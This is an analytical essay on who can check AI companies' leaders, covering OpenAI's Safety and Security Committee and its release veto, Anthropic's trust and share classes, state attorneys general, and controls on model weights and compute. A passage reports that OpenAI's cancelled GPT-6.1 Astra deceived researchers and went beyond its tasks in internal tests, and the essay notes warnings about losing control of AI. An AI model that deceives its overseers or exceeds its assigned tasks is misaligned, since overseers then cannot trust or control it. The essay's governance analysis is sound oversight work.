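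Delaware requires the Foundation to have at least two directors, including the chair of the SSC, who don't serve on the business's board, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). That requirement is easy to meet, and Kolter and Christiano satisfy it.

Paragraph 14 of California's memorandum requires that, besides the chair, "at least one current NFP [nonprofit] director" serve only on the nonprofit's board. Christiano was not a director when the parties signed in October 2025. He counts if "current" means whoever is a director when the year is up. If it means the directors at signing, he doesn't count, and one of those directors has to leave the board of the business.

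The first reading seems more natural, because the second makes the word "current" almost redundant. It would also have reduced the overlap more directly, by taking someone off the second board. But the purpose was presumably to give Kolter a colleague without commercial duties, and a newcomer with Christiano's technical knowledge may serve that purpose better than a banker or a lawyer who had spent a year on both boards. The attorney general's view is the one that matters, because a dispute would reach a San Francisco court only if one of the two parties to the memorandum took it there.

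Neither wording protects Kolter and Christiano once they are in place. The memorandum sets no terms for the Foundation's directors and doesn't restrict their removal, so a majority of their colleagues could presumably vote them out. Investors can't remove them, since the shareholders' power of removal covers only the business's board. OpenAI has to notify California before it makes material changes to the SSC's authority, but a change of members may not count as one. Staggered terms might help. Each nonprofit-only director could have a fixed term of several years, which the Foundation's board could end early only for misconduct and after notifying both attorneys general. A director could then insist on delaying a model without risking the seat.

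### Anthropic's trustees and founders

Anthropic's trustees choose directors without sitting on the board themselves. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October ahead of a planned stock market listing, describes five classes of shares. The trust holds the Class T share, which lets it elect and remove a majority of the authorised directors but carries no claim on profits and no vote on most other matters. According to the filing, the trustees "generally" have this power to elect and remove directors. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, adds that the power has no expiry date.

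The trust currently has four trustees and one empty seat. Neil Shah, who heads the Clinton Health Access Initiative, chairs it. The other trustees are Richard Fontaine, the head of a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. None of them made a career in AI safety, and Mowshowitz (2026) complained in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the trust looks like a body for good governance, not for AI safety.

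Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. Investors therefore can't vote a trustee out, but the other trustees can replace one within a year. This is nearly the opposite of a staggered board. A short term makes a bad appointment easy to correct, but it also means that a trustee who annoys the other three may be gone before the next dispute.

The trust must also fill its seats to keep its majority. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, describes the seven-seat board as it stood on 7 October. Ordinary shareholders had elected Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and Daniela Amodei, the president. Investors with preferred shares had elected Yasmin Razavi. The other four seats belonged to the trust, but one had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May. That left three directors on each side, and the charter let the chief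 executive break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. For about five months, the trust's directors could not have outvoted the others on their own. Dario Amodei would probably have had a conflict in a vote on his own dismissal, but the motion would still have failed if the vote was tied. The trustees could have restored their majority at any time by electing a fourth director.

The listing will also give the seven co-founders a special share, the only one in Class F, which they will hold through a company they own. It will carry 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the directors whom the trust doesn't choose. Each founder owns about 240 million ordinary shares, and Lichtenberg's figures imply that the seven together own roughly a tenth of Anthropic. They have pledged to give away most of that stake, but they will keep the 50.1% even after they do. If a majority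 of the founders cannot agree, the Class F votes are divided in the same proportions as the public shareholders' votes. The share lapses after 90 days with fewer than three founders remaining in the company.

Employees other than the founders will get Class E shares, which vote only on "certain limited matters". Amazon and Google, Anthropic's largest business partners, hold mostly Class N shares, which carry almost no votes and are unrelated to OpenAI's shares of the same name. Neither company can vote out the trust's directors.

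The trust and the founders' company together choose every director (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). If the trust's directors won't act on an objection from the trustees, the trustees can replace them.

### Who can overrule the trustees

Anthropic designed the trust so that it could be amended, and in 2023 Morley and colleagues described three ways to do so. Trustees and stockholders could agree on an amendment. Trustees and directors could also agree on one, but only until the trust gained its majority on the board. A large enough majority of stockholders could amend the trust without the trustees.

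The majority required for an amendment rose as the trust's power grew. According to the Longterm Wiki, an online reference work that relies partly on automated checks, by November 2025 one route to an amendment required 85% of the voting power. Another counted the founders' stock separately and required 75% of it. Holders of just over 15% of the votes could have blocked an amendment by the first route.

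In Anthropic's charter of September 2026, a writer known as loops found no way for other shareholders to overrule the trust. Even turning the Class T share into ordinary stock required the trust's consent. The writer inferred that any override must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published.

Mowshowitz, who read the October filing closely, concluded that the founders "with the employees" can overrule the trust. If so, changes to the trust are presumably among the limited matters on which Class E shares vote. Reaching 85% would have required the support of most of Anthropic's big investors, whereas on Mowshowitz's reading the new structure lets the company's managers and staff overrule the trustees. The public's shares can never carry more than 49.9% of the general vote under that structure.

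### The case for and against a failsafe

Critics of the trust worried mostly about investors. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that stockholders could change the trust without its consent, and that outsiders did not know how many stockholders that would take. It also pointed to a clause that lets the company and some long-standing stockholders sue to enforce the trust agreement. If a handful of investors could have abolished the trust, its power to elect directors would have meant little. A threshold of 85% makes that fear look exaggerated, at least for the period when it applied, but the complaint about secrecy was fair.

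Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes the trust as an experiment, with a failsafe because nobody has tried a trust like this before. The majorities needed to use the failsafe rise over time because Anthropic expects to have learned more and to have less need to correct mistakes. Morley and colleagues add that the failsafe protects stockholders against the trustees.

Fried and Reiter give the longest argument for such protection, drawing mostly on the case of Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, it agreed to a board of independent directors who chose their own successors and could overrule Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. Unilever could not easily remove them. In July 2021 the directors announced, over Unilever's objections, that Ben & Jerry's would not renew the licence of the company that sold its ice cream in Israel. Boycotts and lawsuits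 followed, several American states sold their Unilever securities, and Unilever lost more than $20 billion in market value within months, according to Gioino. Part of that loss came in January 2022, when Unilever's shares fell over its failed bid for a consumer health business. In 2022 Unilever gave the Israeli company everything it needed to sell Ben & Jerry's there permanently.

Fried and Reiter argue that the directors harmed investors and brought about the opposite of what they wanted. They see the same pattern at OpenAI, where Altman stayed and the people most concerned with safety left. In their view, directors whom nobody can remove have too little reason to consider the consequences of their decisions, and a "kill switch" like Anthropic's makes them more careful. Fried told Gioino that trustees who know investors can remove them will back down before that happens.

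Fried and Reiter's evidence is thin, as they more or less acknowledge. They count three companies in the world with such a structure, and investors were unable to remove the directors in only two of them. Fried was also an expert witness in an arbitration connected with one of the disputes. Both disputes can also support the conclusion that the directors had secure seats but no practical leverage. Their decisions did not hold because Unilever controlled the Israeli business and OpenAI's staff could leave. A kill switch would have given Unilever a tidier way to win, but it would not have put a better decision into effect. Fried and Reiter accept that the switch makes trustees more likely to do too little.

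They were writing in May 2026, when investors had the power to overrule the trustees. If Mowshowitz has read the October filing correctly, Fried's prediction would now be that the trustees will back off when the founders and staff object. The same kind of coalition defeated OpenAI's board in 2023. Altman had nearly all the staff behind him but no legal power to overrule the board, whereas Anthropic's founders, with enough of their employees, would have that power over the trustees. This may have some advantage, because a formal vote takes longer than a weekend and employees can vote against the trustees without threatening to leave for a competitor.

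The seven founders, who include Dario Amodei and his sister, would also have to agree among themselves, which Altman, as a single chief executive, did not have to do. Trustees who wanted their directors to dismiss Amodei would be wise to get the support of four of the seven first.

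## Power to block a release, and the attorneys general behind it

In November 2023 OpenAI's directors had no established way to stop a single release. They could give management an order, and if management refused, they could dismiss the chief executive. The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can now halt a model's release without dismissing anyone, and two state attorneys general can go to court over the agreements that protect this power.

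### Why a veto is easier to use than dismissal

Suppose the SSC learns that engineers ran the main safety tests on an earlier version of a model, and it tells management to delay the release three weeks so engineers can repeat them. The chief executive stays, so the board doesn't have to rush to find an interim leader, and OpenAI keeps selling its existing models. If the committee turns out to be wrong, the release is three weeks late.

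A veto also requires much less cooperation from employees than a dismissal does, because they only have to refrain from releasing something. After a dismissal, the board needs hundreds of them to keep working under someone new, and in 2023 nearly all of them threatened not to.

The committee can use its veto several times a year, whereas few directors get any practice at dismissing a chief executive. With repeated use, managers learn what evidence the committee wants, and directors learn which of their objections hold up.

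But a veto can't replace the power to dismiss the chief executive. Directors who don't trust what the chief executive tells them about a model can't judge when to block it. A committee that repeatedly blocked important models would also in effect be running the business, and staff and investors might respond much as they did in 2023.

### Where the committee's authority comes from

At first the SSC could only make recommendations to the full board, according to OpenAI. OpenAI rebuilt the committee in September 2024, and Fortune (2024) reported that the committee would have authority to supervise safety evaluations and delay a launch until the company had dealt with its concerns. OpenAI also promised that the committee would approve the framework for deciding when a model is ready to launch.

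These powers come from a resolution that the nonprofit's directors adopted unanimously on 15 September 2024. Paragraph 9 of the California Attorney General's memorandum preserves those powers and keeps the SSC in the nonprofit. It also commits the Foundation and the business to a contract that gives the committee an "effective approval right" over the business's actions on safety and security. Paragraph 11 confirms that the committee can require safety measures, up to and including halting a release, even when the company's own risk thresholds would permit the release. The Delaware Department of Justice secured the same power for the committee to halt releases.

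The clause about thresholds matters because management writes the thresholds. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets levels of dangerous capability, such as High and Critical, and the safeguards each level requires. Without the clause, managers could argue that any model meeting the framework's requirements was cleared for release. They could also loosen the framework. In February 2026, Anthropic weakened its earlier commitment to pause training if a model's capabilities outran the company's ability to control it, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The SSC could still halt a release if OpenAI made a similar change.

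An approval right is potentially stronger than a power to halt. When a release needs the committee's approval, five busy directors can block it by doing nothing, whereas a committee that can only halt a release has to notice the problem and act in time. The memorandum includes both powers, but it does not list the actions that need approval beforehand.

### What the unpublished documents leave open

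OpenAI has not published the September 2024 resolution or the contract. The memorandum describes the approval right as "consistent with current practice prior to the Recapitalization", but outsiders never saw that practice.

It is unclear who decides whether something is a safety matter. Tyler Whitmer, a litigator who helped write Not For Private Gain's statements, said in an interview for 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI* that the wording arguably leaves this to the committee. If so, the committee's authority is very broad. Management could read the contract more narrowly. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to publish the relevant language and to disclose whether the committee reviewed the company's contract with the Pentagon.

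It is also unclear how far the committee can control models that OpenAI trains and uses internally. Paragraph 11 mentions releases, whereas the resolution passage quoted in paragraph 9 covers safety practices in "model development and deployment". In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026), the committee's newest member, warned that AI systems might soon automate AI research and that people could irreversibly lose control of them. The difference in wording could be very important because that danger arises inside a company, before any release. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Christiano said in November of some of the AI companies' work on algorithms, "I think they should stop that right now." This was his personal view, not a committee decision. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the SSC could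 order such a stop if a majority of its members agreed with him.

The committee's voting rules are unpublished too. If it decides by simple majority and nobody has left, three of its five members must agree. Kolter and Christiano would need a vote from one of the other three, Adam D'Angelo, the retired general Paul Nakasone and the former Sony executive Nicole Seligman, all of whom also sit on the board of the business.

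### The mission-only rule

Delaware law lets a company's charter change how its board exercises its powers. Directors of a public benefit corporation normally balance shareholders' financial interests against other interests, but OpenAI Group's charter requires its directors to consider only the mission on safety and security matters. Paragraph 8 of the memorandum applies this rule to both OpenAI Group's board and the members of the SSC.

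The rule protects a director who votes for an expensive delay. Shareholders could hardly win a lawsuit against the director for ignoring their losses, because the charter forbids the director to consider them. Managers also can't openly argue, as they could at most companies, that the launch is too profitable to postpone.

Managers can still make nearly the same argument in other words. A director may sincerely believe that humanity is better off if OpenAI stays ahead of less careful rivals. That director would vote for release at the same moment as one who cared only about revenue, and a court would struggle to tell them apart unless the minutes recorded their real reasons.

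The rule also covers only "safety and security". In its 2025 statement on the restructuring, Not For Private Gain regretted that the rule does not explicitly cover other decisions where money and mission may conflict, such as lobbying. The group's September 2026 update listed OpenAI as "potentially noncompliant" with the rule, partly because of the Hugging Face incident. The incident is fairly weak evidence of noncompliance, since directors who think only of the mission can still oversee a company that makes serious mistakes.

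### The committee's record

In November 2025 Kolter declined to tell Fortune whether the committee had ever halted a release or required changes to one, because its proceedings were confidential. The first public answer came on 12 May 2026, when he testified in *Musk v. Altman* about the two formal requests for a delay and the other delays that resulted from requests for data. The quoted testimony does not identify the models, how long OpenAI held them back, or what worried the committee.

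Kolter spoke of requesting delays, both in court and to Fortune, whereas paragraph 11 gives the committee authority to *require* measures. He may just have been polite, but the approval right depends on practice before the restructuring. If that practice consisted of requests, a lawyer for the business could argue that the committee never had the power to give orders.

The public record is more detailed on several decisions OpenAI made about its Astra models later in 2026. In early August it slowed work on GPT-6 Astra because the model could carry out cyberattacks, and it told the White House that the release would be late. It paused two weeks of one kind of training and kept its largest planned training run on hold, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, after setting new security requirements.

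GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity, came out on 3 September, 27 days after Axios first reported the slowdown. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes stronger protections against misuse and reports that the model received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor across more than 54,000 simulated tasks. It also acknowledges that the model's reasoning had become harder to monitor. OpenAI was supposed to set out safeguards for Critical models in its Preparedness Framework before it had such a model, but Not For Private Gain found shortly before the release that it had not yet updated the framework. A committee with an approval right presumably had to weigh all this and agree to the release, but the safety overview does not mention the committee.

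On 28 September OpenAI abandoned its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The company confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). In internal tests the model had failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), which drew on a *Wall Street Journal* report.

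Cancelling a nearly finished model is a larger step than delaying one, and it counts in OpenAI's favour. But the news reports attribute the decision to the company. The SSC may have insisted on it in private, or management may have reached the same view first. There was no public disagreement, so the cancellation does not show whether the SSC or management would have prevailed if they had disagreed.

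The same problem affects Kolter's testimony that the company never pushed back. Managers have little reason to resist a request that delays them by only a week or two. A committee that expects resistance may also make only the requests it thinks management will accept, and its record would then look perfect even if the committee were weak. The real test would be whether the committee would block a flagship model, with no end date, soon after a competitor had launched a better one. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Whitmer, doubted whether the members would have the "intestinal fortitude" to do that.

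The delays that executives didn't resist still have some value, because executives who have complied several times will find it harder to claim that the committee has no such power. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, saw the company's August pause as a positive sign. But it adds that nothing ensures that AI companies will keep giving themselves enough time.

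### What the attorneys general can do

Attorneys general supervised charities long before the restructuring, but they had no written agreement with OpenAI to enforce. California's memorandum now gives its attorney general several specific rights, and Delaware's statement includes most of the same rights.

Paragraph 18 requires members of a Foundation board committee to be available to meet the attorney general's office twice a year. Senior people from the business must be available every quarter, and more often if needed. Whitmer regards this schedule as a minimum, since OpenAI would find it hard to refuse an extra meeting. No information about the meetings is public.

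Paragraph 19 requires OpenAI to give the attorney general 21 days' written notice before the Foundation consents to a change of control of the business, a change to its mission, a weakening of the Foundation's Class N rights, or a move of either headquarters out of California. A notice that omits material facts does not count. The notice gives the attorney general time to respond but no veto, so stopping a change would require persuading the Foundation or suing. Material changes to the SSC's own authority also require advance notice, but paragraph 11 sets no minimum period, so a day's notice might be enough.

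The attorney general can hire experts at the Foundation's expense, but only to review transactions that need 21 days' notice. In a dispute over whether a model is safe, California would apparently have to pay for its own experts.

The memorandum requires OpenAI Group to publish an annual report on its mission, which Delaware law does not require of other public benefit corporations. OpenAI does not seem to have published the first report, but the memorandum sets no exact date, so the company might argue that it is not yet overdue. If the report were clearly overdue, this would be the easiest breach for an attorney general to prove, because no judge would need to decide whether a model was dangerous. If an attorney general overlooks a missing report, a threat to act over a contested release is unlikely to worry anyone.

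### If management ignored an order

Suppose the SSC orders OpenAI to hold back a model and management releases it anyway.

The business's board could act fastest. It could tell the chief executive to withdraw the model and dismiss him if he refused, and the mission-only rule would bar its directors from considering the cost to shareholders. If they did nothing, the Foundation could replace them, but that would take the votes of at least four of the same directors, who sit on both boards and would have just accepted the release.

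The Foundation could also sue the business for breaching the contract that contains the approval right. It is not publicly known whether the committee can start such a suit itself or needs the full board's consent. WeWork's directors fought over a similar question.

The attorneys general can act without the board's consent. Delaware's could sue the Foundation's directors for breaching their duty to the mission. California's could take a dispute over the memorandum to the Superior Court in San Francisco, but California signed the memorandum with the nonprofit, not with OpenAI Group. Its contract claim would therefore seem to be against the Foundation, whose own committee had tried to stop the release. The claim could still work, because a judge might order the Foundation to use its power over the business's directors. That would be an indirect way to reach the people who had released the model,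 and California might prefer to rely on its general powers over charities.

A judge can issue a temporary restraining order within days, sometimes within hours, if the applicant shows that waiting would cause irreparable harm. The order could be useful even after the launch, since OpenAI runs its leading models on servers it can switch off, but it would have nearly no effect if the company had published the model's weights for anyone to download.

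Shareholders might also sue, because section 367 of Delaware's corporation law lets holders of 2% of a public benefit corporation's shares enforce the directors' duty to balance competing interests. Whitmer thinks the mission-only rule would make a suit over safety more likely to succeed, but he knew of no reported case in which shareholders had enforced such a company's mission.

The veto is probably more likely to fail through evasion or pressure than through open defiance. Managers who defied it would be breaking a contract in full view of two states, and some of the engineers and lawyers they needed would refuse to help. It would be safer to call the launch a limited preview, much as Altman did with ChatGPT's, or to announce that the company had met the committee's conditions. Staff and investors could also press the committee until it lifted the order, which would leave a court with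 no order to enforce.

### How much the attorneys general add

The best argument for this backing is that it does not depend on anyone OpenAI needs. An attorney general holds no shares in the company, and OpenAI's employees can't weaken the office by leaving for Microsoft. The attorneys general have already prevailed once with a great deal of money at stake, when OpenAI dropped its plan to give the nonprofit no more power than a minority shareholder. Not For Private Gain's 2025 statement quotes Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, as saying afterwards that "we are not shy to go into the courtroom".

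This could help most when the committee is under pressure to give in. A director can tell an angry chief executive that the state might sue if the committee lifted an order for commercial reasons. OpenAI's directors could not say that in 2023. Everyone knew they were free to reverse themselves, so it made sense to keep pressing them.

There is good reason to doubt that the attorneys general would act in time. Jennings began her review of the restructuring on 9 October 2024 and finished it more than a year later, with help from outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026 and had planned to release its successor the next month. Requesting an emergency order takes far less time than reviewing an entire restructuring, but lawyers can make the request quickly only if they already have the evidence.

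An attorney general's limited expertise matters less when the committee has given an order, because the state can rely on the committee's judgement and only has to prove that the business disobeyed. It is a serious problem when the committee approves a dangerous model or lifts an order too early. The state's lawyers would then have to show that five directors, one of them a leading alignment researcher, had put money ahead of the mission, and courts are reluctant to second-guess directors. Attorneys general are therefore much better placed to enforce the committee's orders than to challenge its decisions to allow a release.

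Politics may further limit the attorneys general, whom voters elect in both states. California's memorandum opens with praise for the thousands of jobs and more than a billion dollars that OpenAI brings to the state, and the first promise in it is that the company will keep its headquarters there. Delaware earns a large part of its revenue from companies that incorporate in the state and could move elsewhere. An attorney general who switched off a product would also have to explain the decision to its many millions of users. OpenAI cannot end the memorandum on its own, but a later attorney general could agree to end it or never enforce it.

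In its 2025 statement, Not For Private Gain hoped that the attorneys general would require the SSC to record its reasons when it makes each important decision. The agreements could go further and require the committee to send both offices every order, and every decision to lift one, on the same day. This would add little work. The attorneys general would have a record before they needed it, and the committee would have to explain to them why it lifted an order.

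None of this would have prevented Altman's reinstatement in 2023. No attorney general could have ordered OpenAI's staff to stay, and if they had moved to Microsoft, the nonprofit's board would have had no say over what they released there.

### What a stock market listing could change

Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the Foundation's Class N rights and the SSC's contractual rights will survive the planned listing.

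A listing could strengthen the SSC in some ways. OpenAI would have to warn investors about the committee's power in its prospectus, and securities rules generally require a company to file its important contracts, perhaps including the one containing the approval right. Investors who bought shares after reading the warning would have little ground to complain if the committee later blocked a model.

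A stock market listing would also make it much easier for shareholders to sue over the mission. Section 367 requires them to hold 2% of an unlisted company's shares, and 2% of OpenAI Group was worth about $10 billion at the October 2025 valuation. In a listed company, they need only 2% or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less. A handful of wealthy former employees could meet that threshold. Nobody has tested whether the section covers suits over the mission-only rule.

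On the other hand, a listed company's share price would react to a blocked release within minutes. Committee members and employees with savings in the shares would see the loss in the financial news. At present a delay can go unnoticed outside the company, which has probably made the committee's requests easier to grant.

The committee's powers may be most at risk while OpenAI is preparing the listing, because the company will be rewriting its charter and contracts anyway. California's attorney general need only receive an amendment to the contract "promptly", which could mean after it takes effect, unless the amendment materially changes the SSC's authority. Both attorneys general could ask to see the drafts well before the listing. OpenAI would be eager to avoid a lawsuit then, because a lawsuit could delay the listing.

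## Keeping intellectual property, model weights and computing power outside management's reach

The SSC can order OpenAI to hold back a model, but it does not control the model. Engineers who answer to management maintain its files, Microsoft has a licence to use them, and outside cloud companies own many of the computers it runs on. If staff and partners carried on without the board, as they threatened to do in 2023, an order to stop would affect only the people who chose to obey it. A board could prepare for this by putting something the model needs where managers can't reach it without the board's agreement.

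### Owning a model, holding it and running it

Management can easily bypass a board that has only legal title to a model, only physical custody of it, or only the ability to operate it. A finished model is mostly a very large file of weights. Legal title is the right to decide who may use the file, and physical custody is possession of a copy. Operating the model takes chips, the software that runs it, and engineers who can keep both working.

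Suppose a foundation owns all the rights to a model, but the company has the only copies and rents computers from a cloud provider. If the foundation withdraws its permission, the model keeps running without anyone having to act, and the foundation can only ask a judge to intervene. If the foundation instead has a copy but no legal rights, the company can keep using its own copy, while the foundation can't lawfully use the one it holds. If the foundation controls only the computers, the company can move its copy to another provider and leave the foundation paying for idle chips.

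In November 2023 Microsoft had most of what it needed to bypass OpenAI's board. After the board dismissed Sam Altman, Windows Central quoted Microsoft chief executive Satya Nadella as saying that customers would not have to worry if OpenAI disappeared, because "we have the people, we have the compute, we have the data". The people still worked at OpenAI, but Microsoft did have the computers, and its licence gave it rights to OpenAI's intellectual property.

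Anyone who wants to keep running the company's models without the board needs the legal right to use them, a copy of the weights and enough computing power. The board can prevent this by withholding any one of the three, provided it withholds it from everyone.

### A licence the nonprofit can end

A nonprofit can own the code, training methods and weights and license them to the company. The licence would list the events that let the nonprofit end it, such as releasing a model against the SSC's order. If one occurred, the nonprofit's directors would send a notice ending the licence, and if managers ignored it, a court could order them to stop using the licensed material. Such arrangements are familiar outside AI. The Mozilla Foundation, for example, owns the Firefox trademarks and licenses them to its commercial subsidiary.

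Trademarks are easier to own than model weights. American copyright protects only works by human authors, so it may not cover weights, which a computer produces. The nonprofit would probably have to rely on trade secret law, which protects valuable information only while its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret.

New models are a bigger difficulty, because if the licence covers only what exists on the day of signing, the company will own every later model and the nonprofit will soon own only outdated ones. The contract would have to transfer each new model to the nonprofit as the company trained it. When the nonprofit ended the licence, the contract would also have to end the rights of any partners to whom the company had passed the technology, or they could keep using it. And it should let the nonprofit withdraw one model at a time, because directors would hardly ever end a licence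 if doing so switched off every product the company sells.

OpenAI's nonprofit originally owned its intellectual property. In 2016 it told the US tax authority that it "intends to retain the ownership of any intellectual property it develops", according to ABC News' *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*. It had no commercial arm at the time. The memorandum with California mentions intellectual property "of the NFP or the PBC as the case may be", so the Foundation may still own some, but it does not specify which.

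### The AGI clause

OpenAI also tried a narrower version, in which the nonprofit kept only the most advanced technology. Willison (2026) followed its wording over the years in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. When Microsoft first invested in July 2019, OpenAI said it would license "some of our pre-AGI technologies". It later described AGI technologies as "explicitly reserved for the Nonprofit to govern", as quoted in Not For Private Gain. Microsoft could sell pre-AGI technology, and the nonprofit could decide what to do with AGI, including whether to sell it.

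According to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*, Microsoft would have lost access to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI had declared that it had built AGI. Even then, the nonprofit would have owned the technology without having physical control of it, because Microsoft ran the computers.

The definition of AGI caused more trouble, because OpenAI's charter describes it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which is very open to dispute, and billions of dollars depend on the answer. Willison cites a report in *The Information* that a 2023 agreement used a financial test instead. OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. This was easier to measure but had little to do with safety. A system could be dangerous for years before it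 triggered the clause, and by then investors could expect their full return.

The nonprofit lost the reservation in October 2025. Under the agreement that Microsoft (2025) announced on the day of the restructuring, Microsoft's rights to models and products run through 2032 and include models built after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails". A declaration of AGI, which an expert panel now had to verify, would still have ended Microsoft's exclusivity, the sharing of revenue, and Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which otherwise lasted through 2030. Microsoft supported the restructuring in the same agreement, so giving up the reservation may have helped secure that support.

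In February 2026 Microsoft and OpenAI said that neither the definition of AGI nor Microsoft's exclusive licence had changed. Two months later they changed the terms again. Microsoft keeps its licence to models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI can serve customers through any cloud provider (Microsoft, 2026). OpenAI pays Microsoft a share of revenue through 2030, up to a cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison concluded from that phrase that the AGI clause was gone, and The Decoder also reported its removal. A small part of the clause may survive, since the announcement does not mention the research methods. Nadella told investors that Microsoft planned to "fully exploit" its access, according to eWeek's *Nadella Says Microsoft Will 'Exploit' Its New OpenAI Deal*.

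In a May letter to the attorneys general, Not For Private Gain (2025) listed the nonprofit's ownership of AGI among six safeguards at stake, but its specific requests concerned directors' duties and the nonprofit's powers over the business. Later that year, it called the end of nonprofit governance of AGI "a poignant loss", though it accepted that such governance might be hard to reconcile with a stock market listing.

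A partner's contract can weaken a promise like this long before anyone relies on it. OpenAI's charter promised that if a safer project came close to AGI, OpenAI would stop competing with it and help it instead. According to a *New Yorker* article quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI #16*, Dario Amodei, who then worked at OpenAI, had asked Altman to preserve that promise above all. As the first Microsoft deal was closing, Amodei found that it let Microsoft block any merger. Altman denied that the provision existed, and Amodei read it aloud to him. Altman does not remember this.

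The present licence may also give Microsoft a way around the SSC. The October 2025 terms gave Microsoft rights to OpenAI's research, defined to include models meant only for internal use, so Microsoft may have some claim even to a model that OpenAI never releases. The published terms do not settle whether an SSC order to halt a model would also bind Microsoft. If it would not, Microsoft would still have its own reasons to be careful with the model, but no mission-guarding board could stop it. Excluding any model under an SSC order from the licence would remove the doubt.

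### Consent to sales and access to models

The Foundation's veto over sales of material assets, in paragraph 7 of the memorandum with the California Attorney General, would let its board stop management from selling the leading model to a rival. A licence is harder to classify because the owner keeps the title, and a non-exclusive licence looks even less like a sale because OpenAI can still license the same technology to others. But a licensee with the weights and the code to run them can do nearly everything a buyer could. Microsoft's November 2023 plan to hire OpenAI's staff would not have needed approval, because hiring is not a sale. The attorney general might not hear of an asset sale beforehand, because the 21 days' notice applies only if the sale also changes control of the business or affects another matter on the notice list.

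The Foundation's access to research and models under paragraph 13 could help the SSC test a model under conditions of its choosing, and might support a request for a copy of the weights. But this access does not include a right to withhold the model from anyone else.

Anthropic's trustees seem to have less, since nothing public suggests that the trust owns any of Anthropic's technology or has to approve its sale.

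### Escrow

In escrow, a neutral third party holds something valuable and hands it over when a specified event occurs. Businesses have long used escrow for software they depend on. The supplier deposits its source code with an agent, who gives it to the customer if the supplier goes bankrupt or stops maintaining the program.

An AI company could deposit the weights of each new model with an escrow agent, along with the code and instructions needed to run it. The agent might be required to hand over the deposit if the company launched a model that the SSC had forbidden, or if most of the technical staff left. The Foundation would certify that the event had happened, and the agent would hand over the deposit unless management objected. If management objected, a typical agent would wait for an arbitrator or a court to decide, because it is supposed to be neutral and does not want either side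 to sue.

Besides the delay, an ordinary escrow has the weakness that the company keeps its own copy, so the board gets something to use without taking anything from management. The deposit could also be incomplete. A careful escrow agent would load the model on rented computers from time to time to check that it works, but each test costs money and exposes the weights.

Escrow would suit a model that a company has decided not to release, such as GPT-6.1 Astra. If the company deleted its working copies and left the only encrypted copy with an agent, later managers could not quietly bring the model back. They would have to ask the board or train it again. The company would find it hard to prove that it had deleted every other copy.

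Escrow for a mission-guarding board is mostly an idea borrowed from the software business. No leading AI company is known to have adopted it, and it seems to have had no prominent public advocate.

### A second approval

Banks often require two employees to approve a large transfer, and armed forces apply a similar rule to nuclear weapons. AI companies use such rules for security. Anthropic, for instance, announced in May 2025 that it required two people to authorise access to model weights. This rule makes it harder for one dishonest employee to steal the weights, but both people can work for the same management.

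If moving a model's weights required approval from two people, a mission-guarding board would need one of them to answer to the board. The company would encrypt the weights, and a tamper-resistant device would release the key only after a company engineer and the board's officer had both approved. Any attempt to copy the weights out of the research system, or to load a new model onto the computers that serve customers, would require these approvals, so the officer could block either step by doing nothing.

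This would make the SSC's approval right much harder to evade. Even if managers called a launch a limited preview, the computers would still require the same second approval. The board also would not need a judge to stop a launch. Managers who wanted to go ahead without approval would have to break into their own system, and some of the engineers they asked to help would refuse.

The engineers who maintain the approval system may be able to change its rules, so the board's officer would also have to approve changes to the software. Companies usually want an emergency override in case a dangerous fault needs fixing while the officer is unreachable, but managers could misuse it. An officer who receives hundreds of routine requests a week will probably start approving them without reading them, so the rule should cover only new models and unusual transfers.

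A check on public launches also does nothing about copies that a partner already has, or about a model that researchers use on the systems where they trained it. The models in the Hugging Face incident were running in an internal test, so such a check would not have stopped them. The board could require approval for some internal uses too, but this would slow down everyday research.

### Computing power in the nonprofit's name

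A nonprofit could sign the contracts with cloud providers itself and let the company use the machines. If management defied the board, the nonprofit would tell the provider to cut the company off, and the provider would have to comply. One advantage of using computing power as leverage is that nobody can copy it or take it away on a disk.

At OpenAI's scale, the cost rules out having the Foundation buy the company's computing power itself. OpenAI's $250 billion commitment to Microsoft's cloud exceeds the September 2026 value of the Foundation's entire stake in the business. No supplier would accept the Foundation's promise to pay unless OpenAI Group guaranteed it, and OpenAI Group would then want control of the machines. The Foundation would also have to pay for any capacity it left idle. The company could still look for other suppliers, since Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal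 over OpenAI's computing contracts in 2025. Agreements made before a crisis should settle what suppliers do during a fight between a board and its managers.

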